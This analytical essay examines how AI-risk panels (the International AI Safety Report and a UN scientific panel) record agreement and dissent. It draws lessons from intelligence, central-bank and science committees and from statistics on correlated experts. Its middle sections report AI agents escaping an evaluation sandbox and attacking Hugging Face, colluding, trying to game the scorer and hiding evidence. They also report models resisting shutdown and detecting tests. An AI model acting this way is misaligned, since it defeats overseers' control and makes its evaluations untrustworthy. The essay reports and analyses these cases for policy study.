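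A panel can publish a number that its members don't fully trust, as long as it states their doubt. In 2021, the IPCC gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. It labelled this figure "low confidence".

Estimates of AI risk could easily leave out the worst cases in the same way. A panel may have good data on AI-enabled fraud and almost none on loss of control. If it adds up only the harms it can measure, its total will omit loss of control, the harm its members disagree about most.

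Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer suggested in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013) that scientists tend to prefer the less alarming of their defensible estimates. When they compared past projections with later observations, they found that climate assessments had underestimated important changes more often than overestimated them. They blamed professional norms such as restraint and moderation, which make a scientist who predicts something dramatic look less objective than one who predicts too little.

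The "least drama" hypothesis is plausible, but a set of selected cases can't establish how common the bias is. Climate panels have also overstated risks. In 2007, the IPCC published a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and in 2010 it admitted that the evidence was poor. The hypothesis also applies only partly to AI. Some AI researchers think that warnings of catastrophe damage their field's credibility, while others have built careers on such warnings. A panel made up of the second group might be more reluctant to publish a reassuring sentence than an alarming one.

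### A dissent that the public never saw

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a classified joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's small intelligence bureau disagreed, and the estimate included its "alternative view". The bureau thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to obtain nuclear weapons, but that the evidence did not make a compelling case for a comprehensive programme.

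Much of the dispute was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else, and the State Department's bureau agreed. The bureau also called reports that Iraq was looking for uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

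The CIA published an unclassified version that month, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war. It acknowledged that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the Energy Department's experts. It omitted the State Department's alternative view and many phrases, such as "we judge", that had marked conclusions as opinions. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that removing these qualifications had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

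The White House released the dissent in July 2003, four months after the invasion of Iraq. American inspectors later found no sign of a concerted effort to restart Iraq's nuclear programme after 1991.

No one can know whether an earlier release would have changed any votes. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate, including the dissent, but The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. A dissent has little effect if its intended readers never see it, so an AI panel that prints one should also mention it in the summary.

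The State Department's bureau did not dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which also proved wrong. Readers of the full estimate would have known to look more closely at the conclusion the bureau disputed, but they would have had no similar warning about the others.

### Signed dissents and the replies to them

The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, normally ask their committees to reach a consensus. Members who can't accept a conclusion may publish a signed dissent in an appendix.

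In a 2002 study of fuel economy standards, a majority of the committee estimated that making cars smaller and lighter had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 additional road deaths in 1993. David Greene and Maryann Keller dissented because they thought the data couldn't support such a figure. Their dissent left the rest of the report intact, and legislators could see that the committee disagreed about this one claim.

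Another committee, in *Firearms and Violence* (2005), concluded that the evidence didn't show whether laws making it easier to carry a concealed gun raised or lowered crime. The political scientist James Q. Wilson wrote in his dissent that the laws appeared to reduce murders. The other members printed a reply directly after it, so readers could compare the arguments and look up the data each side used. Later research has tended to go against Wilson. In 2019, John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber estimated that violent crime was 13 to 15 per cent higher ten years after a state passed such a law than it would otherwise have been, though Wilson's claim was about murder.

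Sometimes later evidence supports the dissenter. In 2010, experts at the European Food Safety Authority saw no reason to change the safe daily intake of bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics. One member recorded a minority opinion that recent studies had raised new doubts and that the limit should only be temporary. In 2015, the authority cut the limit from 50 to 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight and made it temporary. In 2023, it cut the limit again, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, although Germany's risk assessment institute disputes that figure.

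All these notes identified a specific claim and gave a reason, so other people could test them. This would be a good requirement for AI panels too. A member who thinks current methods can control AI agents could name the methods and the test that would show them failing. The requirement would also stop a 40-member panel from overloading its report with complaints about tone.

### What the Federal Reserve lost and gained by publishing transcripts

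Openness can also discourage the disagreement it is supposed to reveal. Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff recorded the meetings to help them write the minutes, but most members didn't know that the Federal Reserve kept transcripts. They found out in 1993, when Congress pressed the Federal Reserve, which then agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew that others would read it.

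The Federal Open Market Committee published its votes and named any dissenters, but the votes left out much of the disagreement. Ellen Meade found in *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005) that members disagreed with the chairman, Alan Greenspan, about the interest rate roughly 30 per cent of the time in discussion, but cast only about 7.5 per cent of their votes against his proposals. Some may have changed their minds before the vote, while others presumably thought a small difference wasn't worth a public dissent.

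Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew the transcripts would become public.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to identify the topics in each member's statements. They compared new members with experienced ones, assuming that newcomers had more to prove and would react more strongly to publicity. After 1993, the newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures when discussing the state of the economy, which suggests they were better prepared. In the debate about what to do, they took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to Greenspan's topics.

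Hansen and colleagues also measured how much a member's choice of topics influenced what others discussed later. The newcomers became more influential after the change, which suggests that better preparation mattered more than conformity. But greater influence on the discussion doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

Members who care about their reputations have a reason to hide disagreement from outsiders. Bauke Visser and Otto Swank explained in *On Committees of Experts* (2007) that able experts are more likely to find the right answer, and so to agree with one another. An audience can therefore take disagreement as a sign that some member isn't very able.

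Suppose a committee has two members. Each is equally likely to be a strong expert, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a weak one, who is right 60 per cent of the time. An outsider can't check the answer and only sees whether they agree. If they agree, each member's chance of being a strong expert rises from 50 to 56 per cent. If they disagree, it falls to 40 per cent. Both members therefore look better if they settle their differences in private and announce a single view.

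A panel on AI risk faces the same temptation to play down disagreement on long-range questions, where nobody can check the answer for years. It would be weaker if governments understood that good experts can disagree when the evidence is thin.

Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations, but the Federal Reserve studies suggest it should be careful how it does so. A summary of the arguments on each side, without names, would probably discourage frank discussion less than a transcript would, and would still show governments why the panel chose its wording.

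The Bank of England reached a compromise in 2014 after a review by Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor. It decided to publish transcripts of the meeting at which members explain their decisions, with an eight-year delay, but to keep the earlier, more exploratory discussion private. Members can try out an argument in the private discussion without having to defend it in public later.

### Named and anonymous dissent

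A named dissent lets readers check whether the dissenter knows the subject and whether they have a financial interest in it. This matters on the UN panel, which includes employees of large technology companies. If an anonymous member objected to a finding that AI companies can't control their agents, readers would want to know whether the objection came from one of those employees. People also tend to take more care over a text they have to sign.

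Naming a dissenter can also give the dissent authority. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and insisted on adding a personal appendix to its report. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. People still read the appendix partly because Feynman wrote it, and an unknown engineer with the same figures might have had far fewer readers.

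A panel that accepts only signed dissents will hear objections mostly from members whose careers are already secure. Anonymity makes it easier for the others to object, although it doesn't always protect them. If a panel has only one specialist in biological weapons, everyone will guess who wrote a detailed objection to the section on those weapons.

The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, convenes groups of experts to decide whether something causes cancer. If members interpret the science in significantly different ways, their report summarises each interpretation, gives the reasons for it and indicates how much support it had, without having to name anyone. Readers can judge each argument and see whether it came from one person or nearly half the group, but they can't check the interests of unnamed members. IARC reduces that problem by excluding people with relevant conflicts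 of interest from the groups.

An AI panel could combine the two methods by polling its members anonymously on the most contested sentences and letting any member sign a note of dissent. If ten of 40 members had doubts but only one signed a note, the poll would count all ten and the note would give readers one member's reasons.

The panel could also release the names after five years, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts. Members of the UN panel serve for three years, so many would have left before anyone learned how they had answered. The findings would be badly out of date by then, but governments could see which experts had judged the early evidence well and consider that when choosing the next panel.

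## What the panels have agreed on and where they have divided

AI panels publish very little dissent, so outsiders have to infer from the wording of their reports what members could agree on. The Safety Report is the best source for this because it covered the same risks five times in 21 months, in its three editions and in two short Key Updates in October and November 2025.

A sentence may become firmer from one edition to the next because the evidence has changed or because different people wrote it. Bengio remained Chair throughout, but only four of the 16 people in his 2024 writing group were among the 33 writers of the 2026 edition. The newcomers differed widely in their views. Sayash Kapoor has argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to arrive, while David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), about how humanity could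 lose its influence to AI bit by bit.

The table shows the panels' wording on loss of control, misuse and open release. In an open release, a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

| Question | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems pose no significant risk | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities | They still lack them, but are improving in relevant areas |
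| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems help | One system sometimes planned better than experts with internet access | Several companies could not rule out meaningful help to novices |
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity | Criminals and state-associated groups use AI in attacks |
| Open model weights | No separate section | Judge each release by the risk it adds | Nobody can recall a released model, and its safeguards are easier to remove |

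### A reassurance with more conditions attached

On loss of control, the 2024 interim report and the January 2025 report, published eight months later, describe the same three camps. Some experts found it implausible, others thought it likely, and the rest thought it deserved attention mainly because it would be so severe. The interim report describes the third camp as seeing a "low-likelihood" risk, and the later report changes this to "modest-likelihood". Nobody had measured the likelihood in between, so the new wording may only be a better description of what those experts had thought all along.

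All three main editions also said that the systems of the day could not cause a loss of control. By 2026 this reassurance had become more conditional, because it rested partly on tests that the writers trusted less than they had a year earlier. The October 2025 update warned that some models could detect when they were being tested, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that this had become more common, so that "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment".

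New evidence explains this change better than new writers do, because any competent writing team would have had to mention the evidence. For example, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, and people scored 0.92.

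The range of forecasts for AI progress did not narrow between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 it ran from a slowdown to extremely rapid progress. In 2026, progress up to 2030 could still "plateau near current capability levels, slow, remain steady, or accelerate dramatically", according to a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Everyone on a panel can sign a sentence like this because it includes everyone's forecast. It gives governments a reason not to plan for only one future, but it doesn't help them decide how much to spend on each.

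### Misuse: from "no evidence" to "cannot rule out"

The wording on biological weapons changed more. In the interim report, the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI helped people more than the internet did. By January 2025, a system had sometimes outperformed experts with internet access at planning how to produce such weapons, and one company had raised its own risk rating from low to medium. The January 2025 report added that a real attempt would still take substantial resources and expertise. Later in 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice produce such weapons.

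The 2026 wording is firmer than the 2024 wording, but the standard of proof also changed. "There is no strong evidence that it helps" and "we cannot rule out that it helps" can both be true of the same model. Suppose a company gives 20 novices an AI system and another 20 only the internet, and sets them a harmless laboratory task. Three people in the AI group succeed, compared with one in the internet group. The estimated benefit is ten percentage points, but because the groups are so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −8 to +28. A writer could have reported this result in 2024 as no strong evidence that the system helps, and in 2026 as a failure to rule out that it helps.

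So part of the apparent rise in alarm comes from asking a different question. The new question is probably the right one for a company about to release a model, since a mistake could do extreme harm. But a minister who compares the two sentences shouldn't treat the whole difference as a measured increase in danger. The companies also ran most of these tests themselves, and although their decision to add safeguards shows that they took the possibility seriously, it doesn't show how large that possibility was.

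The findings on cyberattacks became firmer because attacks have victims, and security teams can study what the attackers left behind. According to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026), an AI agent placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, and underground marketplaces were selling ready-made AI tools that lowered the skill an attacker needed. Evidence about real attacks still came largely from AI companies, which can see how criminals use their models but choose what to publish.

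The International AI Safety Report called it unclear in January 2025 whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and still called it uncertain in February 2026. A better tool for finding software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so the answer depends on how quickly organisations repair their systems as well as on what AI can do.

### Open weights: agreement on the trade-off

The interim report had no section on open release. The January 2025 report added one and described a new high-level consensus that people should judge a release by its "marginal" risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, for example from closed models or the internet. People who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still accept that test, because it doesn't define how much added risk is too much.

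The test also has a weakness when companies release models one after another. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, each adds little risk, and a government could accept ten small increases in risk that it would have refused as a single large one. The second Key Update made this problem more pressing by reporting that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

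The 2026 wording is firmer about the drawbacks. Open models are harder to monitor, and their makers can't withdraw them once released. Bengio and colleagues also recognised the benefits, particularly for researchers and companies with little money. The section moved from the chapter on risks to the one on managing them, which makes sense because experts agree on the main facts and disagree mainly about what to do. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called the "responsible openness" of AI models essential for the Global South. A country that depends on foreign companies for closed models has reason to weigh the benefits more heavily than a country where those companies are based.

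### The same questions at the United Nations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expressed more concern about control in its preliminary report of July 2026 than the Safety Report had in February. The panel wrote that AI systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating. The preliminary report's executive summary contains no equivalent of the Safety Report's reassurance about current systems.

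The panel's wording on misuse was less specific than the Safety Report's. The panel wrote that AI "may allow novice private actors" to do harm in fields from fraud to biotechnology, whereas the Safety Report had described what companies found when they tested whether AI could help with biological weapons. The two reports agreed that criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks.

The panel judged developers' ability to prevent misuse to be "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed-weight models and "almost none" for open ones. It also credited open models with a "sovereignty advantage", because users can keep sensitive data at home and no foreign company can cut off their access. It added that the gap in safety between open and closed models would matter more as open models gained capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure. Because this concern depends on what open models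 become capable of, members who disagree about today's models can still agree about a future one.

Some of the agreement between the two reports was to be expected, because Bengio and at least four other members of the 40-person UN panel had also worked on the Safety Report. Hoda Heidari was one of the writers and Balaraman Ravindran an adviser in 2024, Bernhard Schölkopf was a senior adviser in 2026, and Teresa Ludermir was a senior adviser to both editions.

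The UN panel did print conflicting evidence side by side on jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. This is plausible, but the studies may also differ in method or in which workers they covered. Because the panel printed both results, readers can question its explanation. Presenting evidence this way would be just as useful in a paragraph on loss of control.

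### One incident, several accounts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks escaped their restricted environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems without a human directing the individual steps.

The UN panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers have long warned could together lead to people losing control of AI: the system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the user or developer intended), it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. He said that all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

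The panel mainly argued that making such a system more capable can make it worse. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as saying that a system that fails from ignorance improves as it learns, but one that pursues the wrong goal becomes better at pursuing it. The panel concluded that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people will be able to control more capable ones. According to the summary on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* page, the panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It listed practices from aviation and nuclear power as options without recommending any.

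Bengio chaired the Safety Report, which said in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. Seven months later he co-chaired the UN panel, which doubted whether people could reliably control current agents. These statements conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two panels define loss of control differently. In the Safety Report, it means that AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and the agents in July don't qualify because people stopped them. The UN panel's definition requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, and the July agents arguably met it in the days before anyone noticed. Those agents were also newer than the systems the February report covered.

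OpenAI, the evaluation group METR, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, each published a report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

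METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In the brief, the UN panel called their goal "cheating" on an evaluation and said they went to great lengths to hide the evidence. These accounts are compatible, since an agent may study a scorer in order to cheat it, but they suggest different precautions. Securing the answers would stop an agent from stealing them, but an agent that wants to know how it is scored might target any system containing that information.

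Readers can see this difference only because METR published under its own name. If all four organisations had written one report, they would probably have settled on "cheating" or something vaguer. The separate reports also show who is responsible for each judgment, so readers can discount OpenAI's account of its own mistakes.

The UN panel's report, the fourth, drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research, so its agreement with METR about what happened isn't independent confirmation. It added a comparison with other research and a discussion of how a failure at one company could spread across borders. Forty experts from every region also signed it, which makes it easier for a government outside the United States to use than an American company's account of its own accident.

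The panel promised to keep the first, unedited version of the brief available when it posts new versions. This will let outsiders see which sentences the panel softened, something they can't do with the Safety Report's drafts. The EU's panel has offered nothing comparable yet.

### Dissent on substance or on tone?

Several panel members spoke at an event in New York on the day the brief came out. A reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who says the people who develop AI think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Barral replied that investing in fear doesn't help much, which might sound like a rejection of her own panel's warning.

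Ressa complained that people had long talked about AI risk as if "everything is going to die" or else as if it didn't matter, according to The Straits Times. But in July she had said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high, in a statement quoted in Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. She therefore hasn't dismissed extinction, but seems to object to treating it as a matter of faith.

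Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation. He also said that people who argue stridently provoke others to respond in the same way.

In their published remarks, none of the three disputed a finding in the brief. None argued, for example, that the agents had no goal of their own, or that stopping them shows we can control the next ones. On this evidence they differed from Coxon mainly in tone. But tone can reflect substance, since a panel member who thought that AI would probably kill everyone by 2030 would hardly call such language unhelpful. The remarks therefore suggest that these members are less certain of disaster than Coxon's developers are, but don't show whether their own estimates are closer to 0.1 or to 20 per cent.

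The panel took no side in its brief on how likely human marginalisation or extinction is. It wrote that some experts consider these outcomes plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists. Barral, Ressa and Bengio could all sign this statement, whatever probability each had in mind.

### Two complaints from the critics

Critics of these panels think that catastrophic risk gets too much space and that the people who build AI get too little blame.

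The first complaint fits the September brief better than the July report. Of the eight findings that open the report's survey of the evidence, only one is mainly about AI agents, while three are about unequal access to AI or its concentration in a few companies and countries. But the UN panel could have chosen any subject for its first brief, and it chose loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) question that choice in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They think treating the incident as a new kind of risk disguises a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. The obvious reply is that the incident was the year's most striking AI accident, and a panel that ignored it would have looked out of touch.

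Tucker and colleagues disagree with the panel about what happened less than their title suggests. They argue that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had built them to do, because OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules. The panel had also blamed overlooked security, which it called the "default interpretation", and stated in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices". Both sides could agree on every event and still disagree about whether to call the result misalignment or negligence. Both labels can apply, because a company can be negligent by training a misaligned agent and failing to secure it.

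Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case on how to interpret the agents' written reasoning. The panel compared it to motivated reasoning in people and described agents as willingly risking their reward to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text is only a plausible output given the training data and the context, and reveals no intention.

Researchers can partly test this by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the outcome changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short a model's reasoning on questions or inserted mistakes into it. The model's answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. These results come from an older model answering exam questions, so they can't show how far the OpenAI agents' notes drove the agents' actions. But they do count against both taking such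 notes at face value and ignoring them altogether.

Salvaggio traces the complaint about blame to the definition of AI in the preliminary report. In 2019 the OECD, whose definition many governments use, described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it dropped the mention of humans and changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives". The UN panel left out objectives altogether and described systems that "perceive, learn and act". Part of the change makes sense, because a trained system can pursue something that nobody defined, as the July agents did. The panel's report also mentions the makers often elsewhere. It says that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and that the assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

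Salvaggio also says that warnings about extinction give the industry free advertising by making its products sound powerful. They may well do so, but a warning that helps a company's sales can still be correct.

The two sides differ most over the remedy. Tucker and colleagues want companies to be liable for the damage, and argue that supporting this doesn't require accepting a contested forecast of catastrophe. This is an advantage, because a sceptic and a worried expert can both support it today. In the brief, the panel called liability an established tool but pointed to difficulties, including losses too large for one company to pay.

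Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1,000 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most what it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion and it has far too little reason to spend on safety. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce it if insurers were willing to cover such losses. Liability would probably work well for accidents like the one in July, but much less well for the disasters that worry the panel most.

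### Facts, forecasts, standards of proof and values

Sorting these disputes by what could settle them helps to show which ones another year of research might end.

| Kind of dispute | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Did the agents' written reasoning drive their actions? | Experiments and access to the logs |
| Forecasts | Will people lose control of more capable agents? | Events, or early signs that both sides accept in advance |
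| Standards of proof | Is "cannot rule out" enough for a warning? | A threshold that the panel sets beforehand |
| Values | Is a country's independence worth a higher risk of misuse? | A political decision |

The panels agree most on facts that outsiders can check, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. They have listed every position on forecasts and described the trade-offs on questions of values.

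Disputes about standards of proof are the easiest to miss because they look like disputes about facts. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 report that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The press release for the same report said that AI could complete some tasks that take "multiple hours". Both are probably right. Evaluators can measure the length of task that an agent finishes four times out of five or the length that it finishes half the time, and the second is several times longer. Two panel members could therefore disagree about whether agents can do half an hour or several hours of work, even if they accept the same test results.

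One public dispute can also belong to several of these kinds. Bengio signed the scientists' letter of October 2026 that called for international oversight of AI containment, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and Geoffrey Hinton, did not. LeCun puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, and a difference in forecasts would be enough to explain why he didn't sign. But a missing signature is weak evidence of anyone's reasons. Another scientist might share Bengio's forecast and not sign because she distrusts international regulators or wants stronger proof before restricting research.

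LeCun isn't on the UN panel, and the Safety Report doesn't list him as a contributor to its 2024 or 2026 editions. If he had been on the panel, he could have signed its sentence about experts who dismiss extinction as highly unlikely, since it describes his view. Bengio could have signed it too, though the two would still have disagreed about the letter.

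## How much weight a unanimous finding or a minority opinion deserves

A government that reads a unanimous finding needs to know how much the agreement adds to the opinion of one good expert. The French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet answered this in 1785 for groups that vote between two options, one of which is correct. His jury theorem assumes that every member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. It also assumes that members are right or wrong independently, so learning that one was right doesn't change the odds for the next (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under these assumptions, the majority in a group of odd size is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and in a huge group it is almost certain to be right.

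### Nine votes and one chair

If the nine members of a panel judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be right 90 per cent of the time. All nine will be right 4 per cent of the time (0.7⁹) and wrong 0.002 per cent of the time (0.3⁹), so a unanimous panel is about 2,050 times as likely to be right as wrong. Someone who gave the finding even odds before the vote should now be 99.95 per cent sure of it.

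Now suppose that half the time all nine follow the chair, who has no vote and is also right 70 per cent of the time. The panel is then unanimously right 37 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁹) and unanimously wrong 15 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁹). The ratio of right to wrong unanimous findings falls from 2,050 to about 2.5.

| How often all nine follow the chair | Unanimously right for each time unanimously wrong | Chance that a unanimous finding is right |
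|---|---|---|
| Never | 2,050 | 99.95% |
| 1% of the time | 16 | 94% |
| 10% of the time | 3.5 | 78% |
| 50% of the time | 2.5 | 71% |

In the last row, asking nine experts is hardly better than asking the chair alone. Even a slight tendency to follow the chair removes most of the added value of a unanimous vote. Nine people judging independently rarely all agree, so a unanimous vote is more likely to result from members following the chair.

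An outsider who suspects that panel members sometimes all follow the chair should trust a vote of eight to one more than a vote of nine to nil. The one dissent shows that the members weren't all following the chair that day, which raises the odds that the majority is right to about 377 to one. Even a vote of six to three gives odds of 13 to one.

This odd result depends on the members following as a bloc or not at all. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses the more usual model, in which each member decides separately whether to follow the leader. If each does so half the time, unanimity favours the truth by about 26 to one. Karge shows that the correlation between two members' votes in this model is the square of the probability of following, here 0.25. If they follow as a bloc, it is 0.5. So the weight a unanimous finding deserves depends greatly on whether members all defer to a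 famous chair on the same questions, as well as on how often they defer.

Members can also make the same mistakes without a chair's influence or any discussion. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but members may still have read the same misleading study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic theorem for this case, in which adding members can't make a panel more reliable than the evidence they share. If that evidence points to the right answer on four questions out of five and to the wrong one on the fifth, even a huge panel will be right 80 per cent of the time. Safety tests are an obvious candidate for such a shared weakness on AI panels, because members rely on many of the same ones and some models can detect when they are being tested.

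### Forty members who count as three

Statisticians can express the loss from correlated judgments as an effective number of members. Suppose that each member's estimate has an error with variance v (a measure of its typical size, squared), and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. Averaging n estimates adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides the total by n², so the variance of the average is v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The average of m independent members would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

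m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows how quickly the value of extra advisers falls when their errors are correlated. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.3, a panel of forty provides about as much information as three independent members.

| Correlation between members' errors | Panel of 9 | Panel of 40 | Panel of 400 | Limit |
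|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

As a panel grows, its effective number of independent members approaches a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation between members' errors. With r = 0.3, the UN could add 360 people to its 40-member panel and gain the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent member. Choosing 40 people whose errors correlate at 0.1 would more than double the effective number. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports that averaging more professional economic forecasters also brings sharply smaller gains.

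Nobody has measured r for an AI panel, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The correlations psychologists have measured elsewhere are higher. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated* describes 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the 13 count as 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

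But those are correlations between opinions, and the formula needs correlations between errors. Two perfect forecasters would always agree and never be wrong, so experts may agree partly because their opinions all track the truth. The figures therefore probably understate how useful such groups are. A low correlation can also mislead, because a panel can look diverse when its members are careless. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the opinions of two experts who weigh the same evidence in the same way correlate less if each adds more random error.

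*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) also warns that the effective number describes the precision of an average rather than the accuracy of a vote. In the example where nine members follow the chair half the time, r is 0.5 and the effective number is 1.8, yet the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three independent members would be.

### When unanimity is too good to be true

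Agreement can become so complete that it makes a finding less credible. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a police line-up. A witness picks out the suspect 52 per cent of the time if he is guilty and 13 per cent if he is innocent. In one line-up in a hundred, the suspect stands out, perhaps because he looks different from the others, and 90 per cent of witnesses then pick him whether or not he is guilty.

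If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, three witnesses who all pick him raise the probability of guilt to about 94 per cent. No number of unanimous witnesses raises it to 95 per cent, and adding more after the third lowers it. With 13, it is only 52 per cent, because ordinary witnesses disagree so often that 13 identical answers almost certainly mean the line-up was faulty.

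Gunn and colleagues compare this with a Talmudic rule for the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court. The court heard most capital cases with 23 judges, and acquitted a defendant whom all of them found guilty. Their model suggests that the rule made statistical sense, though they point out that the judges talked to each other and so didn't reach independent verdicts.

The same caveat applies to the UN panel. Its 40 members spent 60 meetings looking for sentences they could all accept, so their agreement isn't suspicious in this way, but it shouldn't count as 40 separate opinions either. The warning applies better to private estimates made before the discussion, and only on questions where good experts normally differ. Unanimity is normal on easy questions. If each of nine experts is 99 per cent likely to be right, all nine will be right 91 per cent of the time. Forty members who privately agree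 that criminals use AI in cyberattacks have probably all seen the evidence. But published estimates of the chance of losing control of AI by 2100 run from zero to 99 per cent. If all 40 members privately put it at about 2 per cent, an outsider should ask who chose them and what they had all been reading.

### Three averages for one dissenter

Correlation also weakens a minority's agreement, but by less, because the group is smaller. Suppose 30 members of a panel hold one view and ten hold another, with r = 0.3 inside each camp and no correlation between the camps. The 30 count as 3.1 independent members and the ten as 2.7. The three-to-one majority is then almost an even split, so the headcount is little help in judging which camp has the better evidence. If the ten had all learned their view in one research group, their correlation would be higher and they would count as fewer independent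 members.

When the members give probabilities, an organiser can combine them in several ways. If nine experts put a catastrophe at 1 per cent and one puts it at 50 per cent, the mean is 5.9 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6 per cent. To calculate the last figure, the organiser turns each probability into odds (1 to 99 for the nine, 1 to 1 for the tenth), multiplies all ten together, takes the tenth root and turns the result back into a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

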